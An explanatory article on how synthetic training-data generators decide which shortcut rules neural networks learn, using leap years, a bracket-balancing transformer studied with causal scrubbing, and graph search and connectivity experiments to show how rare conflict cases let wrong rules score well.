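# How Training Data Generators Determine Which Shortcuts Models Learn

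## Why a wrong rule can score well on generated data

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a sentence or a graph, with the right answer, called its label. Many tasks have no existing set of labelled examples, so developers make their own. They write a program that samples random inputs and computes the answers, pay people to write examples to instructions, or have a language model write them. Any such procedure is a data generator. It can produce many examples cheaply, but it also determines, usually without anyone planning it, which kinds of input will almost never appear in training.

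The gaps matter because most tasks have more than one rule that nearly works. The intended rule gives the right answer on every possible input. A shortcut is a simpler rule that matches it on most generated examples but not on all possible inputs. An input where the two rules give different answers is a conflict case for that shortcut.

Leap years are an everyday example. The intended rule, given in the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, is that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 1600 and 2000 were leap years, while 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not. Many people remember only "every fourth year", and for that shortcut 1700, 1800 and 1900 are conflict cases. A generator that draws years at random between 1901 and 2099 never produces a conflict case, so the shortcut is always right on its output. The early spreadsheet program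 Lotus 1-2-3 made a similar error by treating 1900 as a leap year. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, this made leap years easier for the program to handle and caused no harm in almost all date calculations. Excel copied the error to stay compatible.

### The arithmetic of the score

Let d be the share of conflict cases among the generated examples. A model that follows the shortcut exactly is wrong on those and right on everything else, so it scores 1 − d. A full 400-year calendar cycle contains three conflict cases, so d is 0.75% and the score is 99.25%. Low values of d are common. Randomly sampled bracket strings and sentence pairs written by crowd workers both contain few conflict cases for the obvious shortcuts.

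A wrong rule gets the same score on new examples from the same generator, so in-distribution accuracy (the score on such examples) doesn't reveal the shortcut. Testing on held-out data is the standard safeguard against rote learning, but it doesn't help here because the held-out data comes from the same generator. An out-of-distribution test, which uses valid inputs for the same task from a different generator, can expose the shortcut, but only if the second generator produces more conflict cases than the first.

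Many tasks have just two answers, yes and no, and for these the formula splits usefully. Suppose a share p of the examples are positives (the answer is yes). Suppose also that the shortcut never rejects a positive and errs only by accepting a fraction f of the negatives. Negatives make up 1 − p of the data, so d = (1 − p)f, and

score = 1 − (1 − p)f

The 400-year cycle has 97 leap years, so p is 24.25%. Of the 303 common years, 3 are divisible by four, so f is just under 1%.

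Class balancing alone changes p, the share of positives in the training data, but not f, the share of negatives that expose the shortcut. If a designer draws leap years more often until they make up half the data, and otherwise samples as before, f stays at 3/303 and the shortcut's score rises from 99.25% to 99.50%. If positives had started at 90% of the data, balancing would have lowered the score from 1 − 0.1f to 1 − 0.5f, a drop of less than half a percentage point when f is near 1%.

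Adversarial mixing adds examples chosen or written because a model or a known shortcut gets them wrong. This raises f, the share of negatives that the shortcut gets wrong. If years like 1700 and 1900 make up a third of the negatives and the classes are balanced, the shortcut scores 1 − 0.5 × 1/3, or about 83%.

A designer can also sample so that a chosen surface feature no longer predicts the label, which is called feature balancing. A rule that uses only that feature then does no better than always giving the more common answer. But balancing one feature can create a new shortcut. Every leap year is divisible by four, so divisibility by four stops predicting the label only if every non-leap year in the data is also divisible by four. Those non-leap years are all century years, so "reject any year ending in 00" becomes a nearly perfect rule on this data.

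### What training does with the exceptions

The formulas give a rule's score but don't determine which rule a model will learn. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower the loss, which is the average penalty over the examples. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

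In the leap-year data, three years in every 400 are conflict cases. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and the conflict cases account for 0.75% of it, the same as their share of the data. They therefore barely affect the direction of the changes to the model early in training. If the model then learns the shortcut and gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 99% every time, the loss falls to about 0.045, a reduction of more than 90%, with no progress on the conflict cases. Those cases now account for over three quarters of the remaining loss.

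Whether more training then removes the shortcut depends on what else could reduce the remaining loss. Sometimes learning the intended rule reduces it. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, often stay at a partial solution for a long time when learning mathematical tasks, then abruptly reach the full one. In multi-digit addition, for example, the partial solution might get only the final carry right. A researcher who stopped training on this plateau would report a shortcut that more training would have removed.

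A model can also score well with a wrong rule by memorising the exceptions to it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulated a task that it explains with cows and camels, in which the background (grass or sand) matches the animal in 90% of the training examples. The background signal was scaled up fivefold so that the model would learn it faster. When the examples carried no individual noise, the model learned the background first and then shifted to the animal. When each example had its own noise, the model used that noise to memorise the exceptions, reached zero training loss and failed on new exceptions. Memorising the exceptions had left no loss for the true feature to reduce. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) had already hypothesised that training favours whichever solution leaves the fewest points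 to memorise, in which case rare exceptions would do the least to discourage a shortcut. In generated data, the opportunity to memorise depends on the generator. A program that samples new inputs for every training step offers few repeats to memorise, while a fixed collection of crowd-written pairs that the model sees several times offers many.

The model can also patch the first shortcut with a second, "divisible by 4 but not by 100." This rule correctly classifies all the years the first shortcut got wrong, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900. It fails only on years like 1600 and 2000, which are one in every 400, so the score rises to 99.75% even though the rule is still wrong.

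The model may also be unable to implement the intended rule. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with a given number of layers can handle paths in a graph only up to a certain length, however much it is trained.

### Why the simple rule comes first

That networks pick up simple, easily read features has been common knowledge for years. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected cases from across the field, among them image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. They traced the pattern to several causes at once: the network's architecture, the training data, an optimisation method biased towards simple functions, and a standard loss that lets learning stop once a simple predictor works. Their label for it, the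 "Principle of Least Effort", comes from linguistics and names the pattern more than it explains it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact account, which treats learning as data compression. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits for every training example that it predicts badly. A shortcut is cheap to describe and the intended rule is cheap to run, so the intended rule becomes the better bargain only when the number of examples exceeds

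N\* = (extra bits to describe the intended rule) / (extra bits per example that the shortcut costs)

Rare conflict cases shrink the denominator, which raises N\*. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, adding misleading cues such as colour to the digit's shape. Across many versions of the task, the data sizes at which they predicted networks would switch features correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks actually switched.

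More data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem. The compression account assumes that training finds the simplest rule, but it may not. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. With the number of training steps fixed, giving a transformer more distinct examples could slow its learning enough to lower its final accuracy. The effect shrank but did not vanish when the number of steps grew with the data. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, flipped random bits in the training inputs and found that transformers could get stuck on a wrong function that scored about as well as the right one on equally noisy validation data. They fixed this by adding a penalty to the loss for functions whose output flips easily when one input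 bit changes.

### Difficult inputs and conflict cases

An input's difficulty, meaning how much computation it requires, is separate from whether the shortcut and the intended rule conflict on it. People who suspect a shortcut often make the data harder, but this doesn't necessarily add conflicts. The year 52,816 takes more long division than 1900 does, yet the shortcut and the intended rule agree on it. Replacing all the four-digit years with random five-digit years would have made every example more laborious and left d at 3 in 400.

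Harder training data can favour the wrong rule. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, graphs within the model's capacity push training towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push training towards a crude heuristic, because only the heuristic lowers the loss on them.

### Evidence about what the model computes

A trained model's mechanism is the computation that produces its answers. Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. Within a layer, several attention heads bring information to each position from other positions, and each head learns how much to draw from each one. Another component processes each position separately. The list of numbers at a given layer and position is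 called an activation.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In their training sequences, the answer was always at the halfway point. A model could therefore search for the earlier trigger, the intended rule, or copy the token at the halfway point. Both methods score 100% on the training data. They give different answers only when the first trigger is somewhere else, so a model's behaviour on these conflict cases is one kind of evidence about which method it uses.

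Such a test can rule out only the one shortcut it was designed to detect. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location (stars and moons always appeared in different corners). It used location, so it would have passed a test that randomised only the objects' size to catch pixel counting. The conflict cases must also be new to the model, because *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small portion of a network's neurons can memorise the exceptions in the training set, giving high accuracy on those exceptions but poor accuracy on new ones.

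The other kind of evidence comes from intervening on the activations. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) explains the main technique, activation patching, with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in the new context. Reading an activation gives weaker evidence, since information can be present in a layer without the model using it. To test for a shortcut, a researcher can patch between two inputs that differ in the shortcut's feature but have the same correct answer, and see whether the model's answer follows the feature.

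A single successful patch doesn't establish much, because the transplanted activation may create an internal state that never arises in normal use, or several parts of the network may do the same job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that patching a component restores the behaviour, that disabling it destroys the behaviour, and that the effect carries over to examples not used to find it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) adds that researchers usually patch one place at a time, and that an explanation can fit all of those measurements and still mispredict what happens when two attention heads change together. For one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, however, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the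 median run. Measuring this required a separate experiment that changed both heads at once.

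## A bracket checker trained on random strings

Comparing the number of opening and closing brackets is a simple but wrong way to check whether a string is balanced. The string `(()())` is balanced because every opening bracket is closed later in the string. The string `())(` has two of each kind but is unbalanced, because its last bracket is never closed. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used bracket checking to try out a method for testing explanations of neural networks. Its researchers had trained a small transformer, with three layers and two attention heads per layer, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

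The intended rule combines two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting test requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening brackets at any point as the string is read from left to right. The obvious shortcut is to apply only the count test. Its conflict cases are strings that pass the count test but fail the nesting test, such as `)(` or `())(`.

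Redwood's generator produced 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% were random strings of even length, and Redwood oversampled the balanced ones until they made up about 26%. The rest were special cases (the empty string and strings of odd length) and "tricky" strings that had fooled other models, which makes this a mild case of adversarial mixing. These figures rule out an even split between balanced and unbalanced strings, although Redwood's write-up calls the set class-balanced, which would normally mean that. Even if every string in the remaining 8% were balanced, balanced strings would make up only about a third of the set. When the researchers shuffled the model's answers among the random strings, 61% still matched the labels, which also fits a split of 26 to 74 (0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.615).

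### How well counting alone scores

The counting shortcut's score on random strings of a fixed length can be calculated exactly. There are 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 brackets, about 1.1 trillion. About 138 billion of these (12.5%) have 20 brackets of each kind, and exactly one in 21 of those is balanced, or 6.6 billion strings (0.6% of the total). A model could therefore score 99.4% on such data by always answering "unbalanced", while one that answered "balanced" whenever the counts matched would score only 88.1%. Designers have to include balanced strings more often than chance would, or training will do little to make the model use the brackets at all.

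Counting gives wrong answers only on unbalanced strings that pass the count test. About 12.0% of unbalanced strings pass, so f is 0.120 in the score formula. Counting therefore scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.120, or 94.0%, when half the strings are balanced, and 91.1% when 26% are.

Two checks improve the rule and take almost no computation. A balanced string must start with an opening bracket and end with a closing one, so the rule can also reject any string that fails at either end. The table gives the score of each version on strings of length 40. In the last column, half of the unbalanced strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and are otherwise random.

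| Rule | Random strings, 26% balanced | Random strings, 50% balanced | Half the unbalanced strings have equal counts, 50% balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 91.1% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Equal counts, starts with an opening bracket | 95.8% | 97.1% | 88.1% |
| Equal counts, starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one | 98.1% | 98.7% | 94.5% |

Raising the share of balanced strings from 26% to 50% makes all these wrong rules more accurate. Changing which unbalanced strings the generator produces makes them less accurate, but the rule that counts brackets and checks both ends still scores 94.5%. More than a fifth of random conflict cases look right at both ends, as `())(()` does, and the rule gets these wrong. With full feature balancing, where every unbalanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, counting alone would score 50%, and counting plus checking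 both ends would still score 89.0%.

Length matters too, in a direction that a designer might not expect. Among unbalanced strings of 10 brackets, 21.4% pass the count test, so counting scores 89.3% with equal classes. At length 40 it scores 94.0%. Longer strings take more work to check and yet expose the shortcut less often. (Redwood's strings varied in length, so the exact scores on its data would differ from those in the table.)

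Redwood's model scores 99.99% on random strings, well above any rule in the table, so it must do more than count and check the ends. But it performs poorly on the tricky strings, even though its training data included some.

### What the heads compute

The researchers had already analyzed the model's internals by hand and had a fairly detailed account of how it works. They number layers, and the heads within each layer, from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third and last layer. The model produces its answer at the position of a marker placed before the first bracket.

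Head 0.0 counts brackets by spreading its attention at each position roughly evenly over that bracket and all later ones. Opening and closing brackets push its output in opposite directions, so the output measures the share of these brackets that are opening ones. The count test requires this share to be exactly half at the first bracket. The nesting test, read from right to left, requires it to be no more than half at every other position, because a surplus of opening brackets from there to the end could not be closed. The parts of the first two layers that process each position separately turn the shares into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the count result from the first bracket to the marker, and head 2.1 checks whether the nesting test has failed anywhere.

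Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to whether the first bracket is an opening one. This check is redundant under the intended rule, because the nesting test already rejects any string that starts with a closing bracket. The two heads effectively compute the shortcut in the table's second row, which is correct on about 96% of data like Redwood's. Head 2.1 supplies the rest of the intended rule.

To test this account, Redwood used causal scrubbing, a method related to activation patching. The researchers write down what information each part of the network is supposed to carry, then replace that part's output with its output on a different string, chosen at random from those for which that information is the same. If head 2.1 carries only the result of the nesting test, its output on any other string with the same result should work equally well. For parts the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, they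 can use the output on any string. They score the hypothesis by how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale where 100% is the intact model (a loss of 0.0003) and 0% is the model with its answers shuffled (a loss of 4.30).

A hypothesis in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 test only the counts, and head 2.1 tests the nesting, recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first bracket raised this to 93%. The researchers remarked that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The two hypotheses differ only on strings that have equal counts and start with a closing bracket. At length 40, these make up less than 5% of a set in which 26% of the strings are balanced. So when a generator rarely produces conflict cases, a wrong explanation of a model can go unnoticed, just as a wrong rule learned by the model can.

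The combined hypothesis recovered 72% when it also specified how the three heads get their information. That number is hard to interpret on its own. In one control, heads 1.0 and 2.0 received the output of head 0.0 on a random string, as though they didn't depend on head 0.0, and the recovery was still 84%. The hypothesis that they did depend on it recovered 88%.

One of the researchers later pointed out in a comment that the model's loss under the 72% hypothesis is 1.22, while a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of about 0.57. If the scale's zero were set at this constant guess, the 93% would fall to about 48%, the 88% to about 9%, and the 72% would become negative. The researcher's defence was that scrubbing leaves the model as confident as before, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, and that recalibrating the scrubbed model's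 confidence should be enough to bring its loss well below the constant guess's. The accuracy figures partly support this, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. A reader replied that outsiders have no reason to care about worse-than-constant results without a very thorough justification. On either scale, the claim about which head performs which test has better support than the claim about how the heads get their inputs.

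All of these experiments used random strings. Redwood left out the tricky strings because the model does badly on them, and an explanation of good performance can't cover cases where performance is poor. Its researchers wrote that if they redid the work, they would train only on random strings, so that the training data would match the behaviour they were explaining. That would test causal scrubbing more cleanly, but it would be less useful for finding out what adversarial mixing does. The existing model can't show this either, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without the tricky strings to compare it with.

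### When the training data contains no conflict cases

Redwood's random strings included few conflict cases. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) left them out altogether in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. Half of their training strings were balanced and the other half had unequal counts, so counting and the intended rule agreed on every example. They trained 270 transformers on 200,000 such strings, showing each string five times. The models varied in the number of layers (one, two or three), heads per layer (two or four), weight decay (a setting that pulls the network's adjustable numbers towards zero during training), random starting values and order of the examples. Every model reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 conflict cases, all strings that counting accepts and the intended rule rejects.

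The models learned different rules. Sixty-six accepted every conflict case, and 61 of those had a single layer. Two-layer models tended towards nesting, and only 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the conflict cases. Three-layer models were spread across the whole range of rejection rates. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the conflict cases, and only three rejected them all. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, pushed one- and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting.

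Randomness in training also had a large effect. Li and colleagues compared models that differed only in their starting values or only in the order of their examples. The share of conflict cases that the models rejected often differed by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme comparisons by over 90. Neither source mattered more than the other. The training data did not favor either rule, so something as arbitrary as the random seed could determine which one a model learned.

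Models that ended up checking nesting often started doing so long after they had fit the training data. The training data contained no conflict cases, so loss on such cases can't explain this late change.

The researchers also found a rule they had not planned for. Eighteen one-layer models trained without weight decay rejected about 55% of the conflict cases. The models agreed with one another on almost every string, so they were not guessing. They accepted strings that started with an opening bracket and rejected the others, and about 55% of the test strings happened to start with a closing bracket. This rule would fail on half of the unbalanced training strings, so the models can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that later learning suppressed it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many other one-layer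 models appeared to go through the same phase before they learned to count.

### Predicting the rule from the inside

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to predict each model's behaviour on conflict cases using only how it processed ordinary strings. They looked for heads whose attention separates the positions where a string has closed too many brackets from those where it hasn't, and predicted that any model with such a head would reject most conflict cases. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of those with such a head. About a third of the models that rejected most conflict cases had no such head, which is not surprising, because earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

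A fairer test is to predict the behaviour of models that were not used to build the predictor. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Predicting from the presence of such a head scored 0.85. Predicting from a model's depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95, so there is little need to look inside a model when similar models are available for comparison. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the comparison set, depth, width and weight decay scored only 0.54, while the heads scored 0.73.

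These heads predict the rule but don't necessarily implement it. Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Some models had heads that, on conflict cases, had focused on the positions with too many closing brackets. These models became worse at rejecting conflict cases, as expected if the heads were doing the nesting test. Models with heads that had focused on the remaining positions became better at rejecting them, so the attention pattern had been interfering with the rule it helped to predict. The reversal may be particular to brackets. In a second experiment, with models that turn English statements into questions, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns had almost no effect.

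On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and this effect was only weakly related to the effect on conflict cases. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. This is a reason for caution about Redwood's results, which come entirely from random strings, although some of those were conflict cases.

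### Changing the rule without adding a conflict case

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, showed that the generator can determine which rule a model learns even when both rules fit the data perfectly. They kept the same bracket task and changed only the mix of unbalanced strings, all of which both rules reject. Half of the strings were still balanced, and none was a conflict case.

They chose the new strings using a measure of complexity, which is roughly how precisely training has to set the network's parameters for a solution to work. According to their theory, training should favour less complex solutions among those with equal loss, so they looked for strings that would raise the complexity of one rule more than the other's. They then trained 100 new models on each altered set.

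In one set they replaced over a third of the unbalanced strings with strings that would be balanced without two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Someone who wanted a better nesting checker might well add near misses like these. Models trained on the original data rejected 31% of the conflict cases on average. Those trained on the new data rejected 0.4% on average, and all 100 learned to count. Measurements on the earlier models fitted the theory, as the new strings made nesting more complex and left counting about as complex as before.

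The other set added strings whose counts of opening and closing brackets differ by two and that have too many closing brackets for at least as much of their length as they have too many opening ones. This moved the models towards nesting, and they now rejected about 50% of the conflict cases on average. Wang and Murfet had expected these strings to make counting more complex, but complexity fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. They had predicted the behaviour correctly but for the wrong reason, which suggests that the method is not yet a dependable guide for designing a generator. They attribute the weaker effect partly to how common such strings already were. Random sampling produces about 3,700 of them per 100,000 strings, compared with about 500 near misses.

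### Sound and faulty mechanisms in the same model

So far each model has followed one rule, apart from the one-layer models that treated unfamiliar strings differently. Larger language models are messier. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on finishing a line of code with the right number of closing brackets. These models learned from large collections of text rather than from a bracket generator. Their vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the right token in a single step. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and the four GPT-2 models never got the four-bracket cases right.

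Rai and colleagues measured what each attention head and each neuron (a single unit in the parts that process positions separately) contributes directly to the scores of the four tokens. Most of the useful ones were reliable for only one of the four answers. They also tended to raise the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one, so the model's choice came from adding up many noisy contributions. A few heads were much more reliable. In CodeLlama-7b, a model trained for programming, one head ranked the right token first almost every time for all four answers, while the full model averaged 96% because other parts sometimes outweighed that head.

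If that is the problem, amplifying the reliable heads should fix it, and it mostly did. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads boosted, GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. The smallest model, GPT-2 Small, still failed on four, and the researchers could not explain why. Boosting 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, and Llama2-7b's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

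For the bracket checkers, this means a model can fail a conflict case even though some part of it computes the right answer. There is less evidence that these heads work in general. Every prompt for a given answer follows a single template and differs from the others only in a three-digit number, so a head could score 100% by telling four templates apart. However, the best CodeLlama head attends mostly to the first function name whose bracket is still open, which looks more like tracking brackets than recognising a template. Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may have exaggerated how well the boosting works.

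## Graph search and connectivity: adding difficult graphs and removing impossible ones

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges that link some of them. Finding a route on a map means following edges from node to node, and so does chaining facts such as "all pandas are bears" and "all bears are furry". Some graphs take many more steps than others, and whoever writes the generator can control how many. Two studies of small transformers reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got a model to search correctly by adding many graphs that need a long search. Ye and colleagues, whose proof about path lengths came up earlier, got a model to work out which nodes are connected by removing the graphs with the longest paths.

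### How far the model has to look

The search task uses directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the edges in random order and specifies the start and goal nodes. The model must output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

Suppose A leads to B and E. B leads to C, which leads to the goal, D. E leads to F, which is a dead end. The model starts at A and has to choose between B and E. The names are random, so it can choose reliably only by following the edges further. Saparov and colleagues call the number of steps this takes the lookahead. It is the length of the path from the start to the goal (here three edges) or of the longest path that leaves the start another way and stays separate from the first (here two), whichever is smaller. The lookahead here is two, because after two steps the search has hit the dead end at F and only B remains.

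Lookahead measures difficulty and also determines where an obvious shortcut fails. A model could search one or two steps ahead and guess if it hasn't found the answer. All the conflict cases for this shortcut have longer lookaheads, so adding graphs that take longer to search adds conflict cases, unlike adding bigger numbers in the leap-year example.

Saparov and colleagues compared three generators. The first, which they call naive, arranges the nodes in a line and gives each node one to four parents, chosen at random from earlier nodes. It then shuffles the node names and picks a start and a goal, trying again if no path connects them. A long lookahead requires two long paths that leave the same node and stay separate, which random edges rarely produce. In graphs with 41 nodes, the lookahead is usually one or two. The probability falls exponentially for longer lookaheads, and a lookahead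 above six is extremely unlikely.

Other generators have the same gap. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) examines SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark for networks that learn graph algorithms. The benchmark's 6,000 training graphs have ten nodes on average, and only 5% require five or more search steps to reach the farthest node. In the whole set, only 156 nodes take six or more steps to reach. Adding 200 hand-built graphs with 128 nodes each would supply more than 11,000 more such nodes.

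The star generator, which follows earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, puts the start at the centre and runs several chains of equal length outwards, with the goal at the end of one of them. The lookahead is the length of the chains, so long lookaheads are easy to produce. But every node except the start has exactly one incoming edge, so a model could trace the path back from the goal without having to choose between edges. This method doesn't work on graphs where nodes have several parents.

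The balanced generator first builds a path of the desired length from start to goal, then adds wrong branches that are equally long or one edge longer. This graph alone would have the same giveaway as a star, so the generator also adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. It makes every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common. The maximum for a 41-node graph is 20 because two separate 20-edge paths from the same start use all 41 nodes.

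### Results by generator

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, each on 883 million examples from one generator. They generated new examples throughout training and removed any that appeared in the test set, so a model could not score well by memorising.

| Training graphs | Lookaheads in training | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Mostly 1 or 2 | Low at longer lookaheads, including 5 |
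| Star | Chain lengths equally common | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| Balanced, up to 20 | Equally common | Near perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, up to 12 | Equally common | Extends to 13 and 14, but no further |

The naive generator occasionally produces graphs with a lookahead of 5, so the first model was trained on some of them but still failed on such graphs. There were too few for it to learn to search that far.

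The star-trained model did worse than the balanced one despite being trained on many long searches, so long searches alone were not enough. The balanced generator also removed the giveaway in the incoming edges, which is a form of feature balancing. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because no generator made the lookaheads equally common on varied graphs while keeping the giveaway. The star-trained model may also have done badly on naive graphs just because they look so unlike stars.

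### Path merging, layer by layer

Saparov and colleagues next asked how the successful models search. They hypothesised that each node's activation stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets.

On a path of nine nodes numbered in order, each node adds its successor to its set in the first layer, so node 1's set contains node 2. In the second layer, node 1 copies the set of node 2, which extends to node 3. In the third, it copies the set of node 3, which now extends to node 5, and in the fourth, it copies the set of node 5, which now extends to node 9. Every node does this at the same time. The distance doubles with each layer after the first, so six layers could in principle cover 32 steps.

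To look for this algorithm, the researchers set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value and noted which changes lowered the score of the model's answer. For each weight that mattered, they used a form of activation patching to find what it depended on. They replaced a node's name with an unused one, or blanked out a position in the input, and measured the effect on that weight alone. From the results they reconstructed how information moved through the layers. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path to the final answer.

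They applied this to models that had learned balanced graphs almost perfectly, using 100 inputs for each lookahead from 1 to 20. Path merging explained almost all the inputs. The method did not find path merging in an untrained model, so it doesn't find merges everywhere. However, it discards any attention step that fits neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. It can therefore show that the merges are present and affect the answer, but Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use other rules on some inputs.

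The learned algorithms differed in detail from the textbook version. The model trained on lookaheads up to 20 worked backwards, storing for each node the nodes that lead to it. In its first four layers, nodes on the correct path mostly copied from nodes one, one, two and four steps away, as the doubling scheme predicts. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 seemed to search backwards in some layers and forwards in others. Many merges were also smaller than they could have been, since a model with six layers has more than it needs. Saparov and colleagues think these smaller merges explain why the second model stopped at 14. Its training didn't require the sets to grow as fast as possible, so it learned a version of the algorithm with a shorter range.

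### Larger graphs

Even with balanced data, learning became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of different sizes, with 14 random seeds per size and 236 million examples per model. The share of models that reached 99.5% accuracy on their training data shrank towards zero with increasing graph size. A shortage of layers is unlikely to be the reason, because if each layer doubled the number of steps searched, eight layers would cover far more than the 20 steps that a 41-node graph can require.

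Making the models bigger didn't help either. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to how long it took to find the full one. Some of these failures could be long plateaus that more training would end, as in the addition example. The models were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues left open whether much larger ones would succeed.

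They got a similar result when they rewrote the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", which turns the search into finding the next step of a proof. They also let models search one step at a time, writing down each node visited and backtracking at dead ends. Three layers were then enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs still took longer to learn. Bigger models needed fewer examples for this version but more total computation.

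### Random graphs and two chains

Ye and colleagues studied connectivity in undirected graphs. The model receives a table of edges and must decide whether there is a path between each pair of nodes. Their main generator takes 20 nodes and includes each possible edge with a probability of 8%, which gives about 15 edges on average. They trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion of these graphs, showing each one only once. On new random graphs, the model almost always got every pair right.

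They then tried two simple kinds of graph. One consists of two separate chains of ten nodes, and the other of two separate cliques of ten nodes. In a clique, every node has an edge to every other. The share of graphs that the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero on both kinds. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers fixed this.

Two chains are a more informative test than two cliques. Two cliques have 90 edges, so a model might fail on them only because it has never seen a graph that dense, while two chains have 18 edges, close to the training average.

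### Why the limit is a power of three

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to a running total. They proved that an L-layer version can be correct on every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L. Diameter here means the greatest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes.

The factor of three comes from how attention works. Suppose each node has a list of all the nodes within m steps of it. In the next layer, a node can copy the list of any node whose list overlaps with its own. That node may be up to 2m steps away, and its list extends m steps further, for a total of 3m. The input already lists the immediate neighbours, so the range is three steps after one layer, nine after two and 27 after three. In path merging, a node copies only from nodes already on its own list, so the range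 only doubles.

If none of the weights are negative, this limit is exact. Whatever the weights, the model will fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. Ye and colleagues trained models without restricting the weights to be nonnegative, but the limit still held. Two- and three-layer models were at least 99% accurate only for pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and a standard two-layer transformer had the same 9-step limit.

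A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of nine, which is the most that two layers can handle. The model's design therefore allowed it to solve the two-chain test, but training had led it to some other rule.

### How difficult graphs strengthen the shortcut

Ye and colleagues proved that if a layer of the simplified model treats all nodes alike, regardless of label, its weights split into two parts, which they call channels. The algorithmic channel combines information only between nodes whose lists overlap. The heuristic channel adds up information over all the nodes and sends the totals to every node, regardless of the edges between them. In effect, it predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. This is often right on random graphs, because nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large group, but it is always wrong for two nodes in different cliques.

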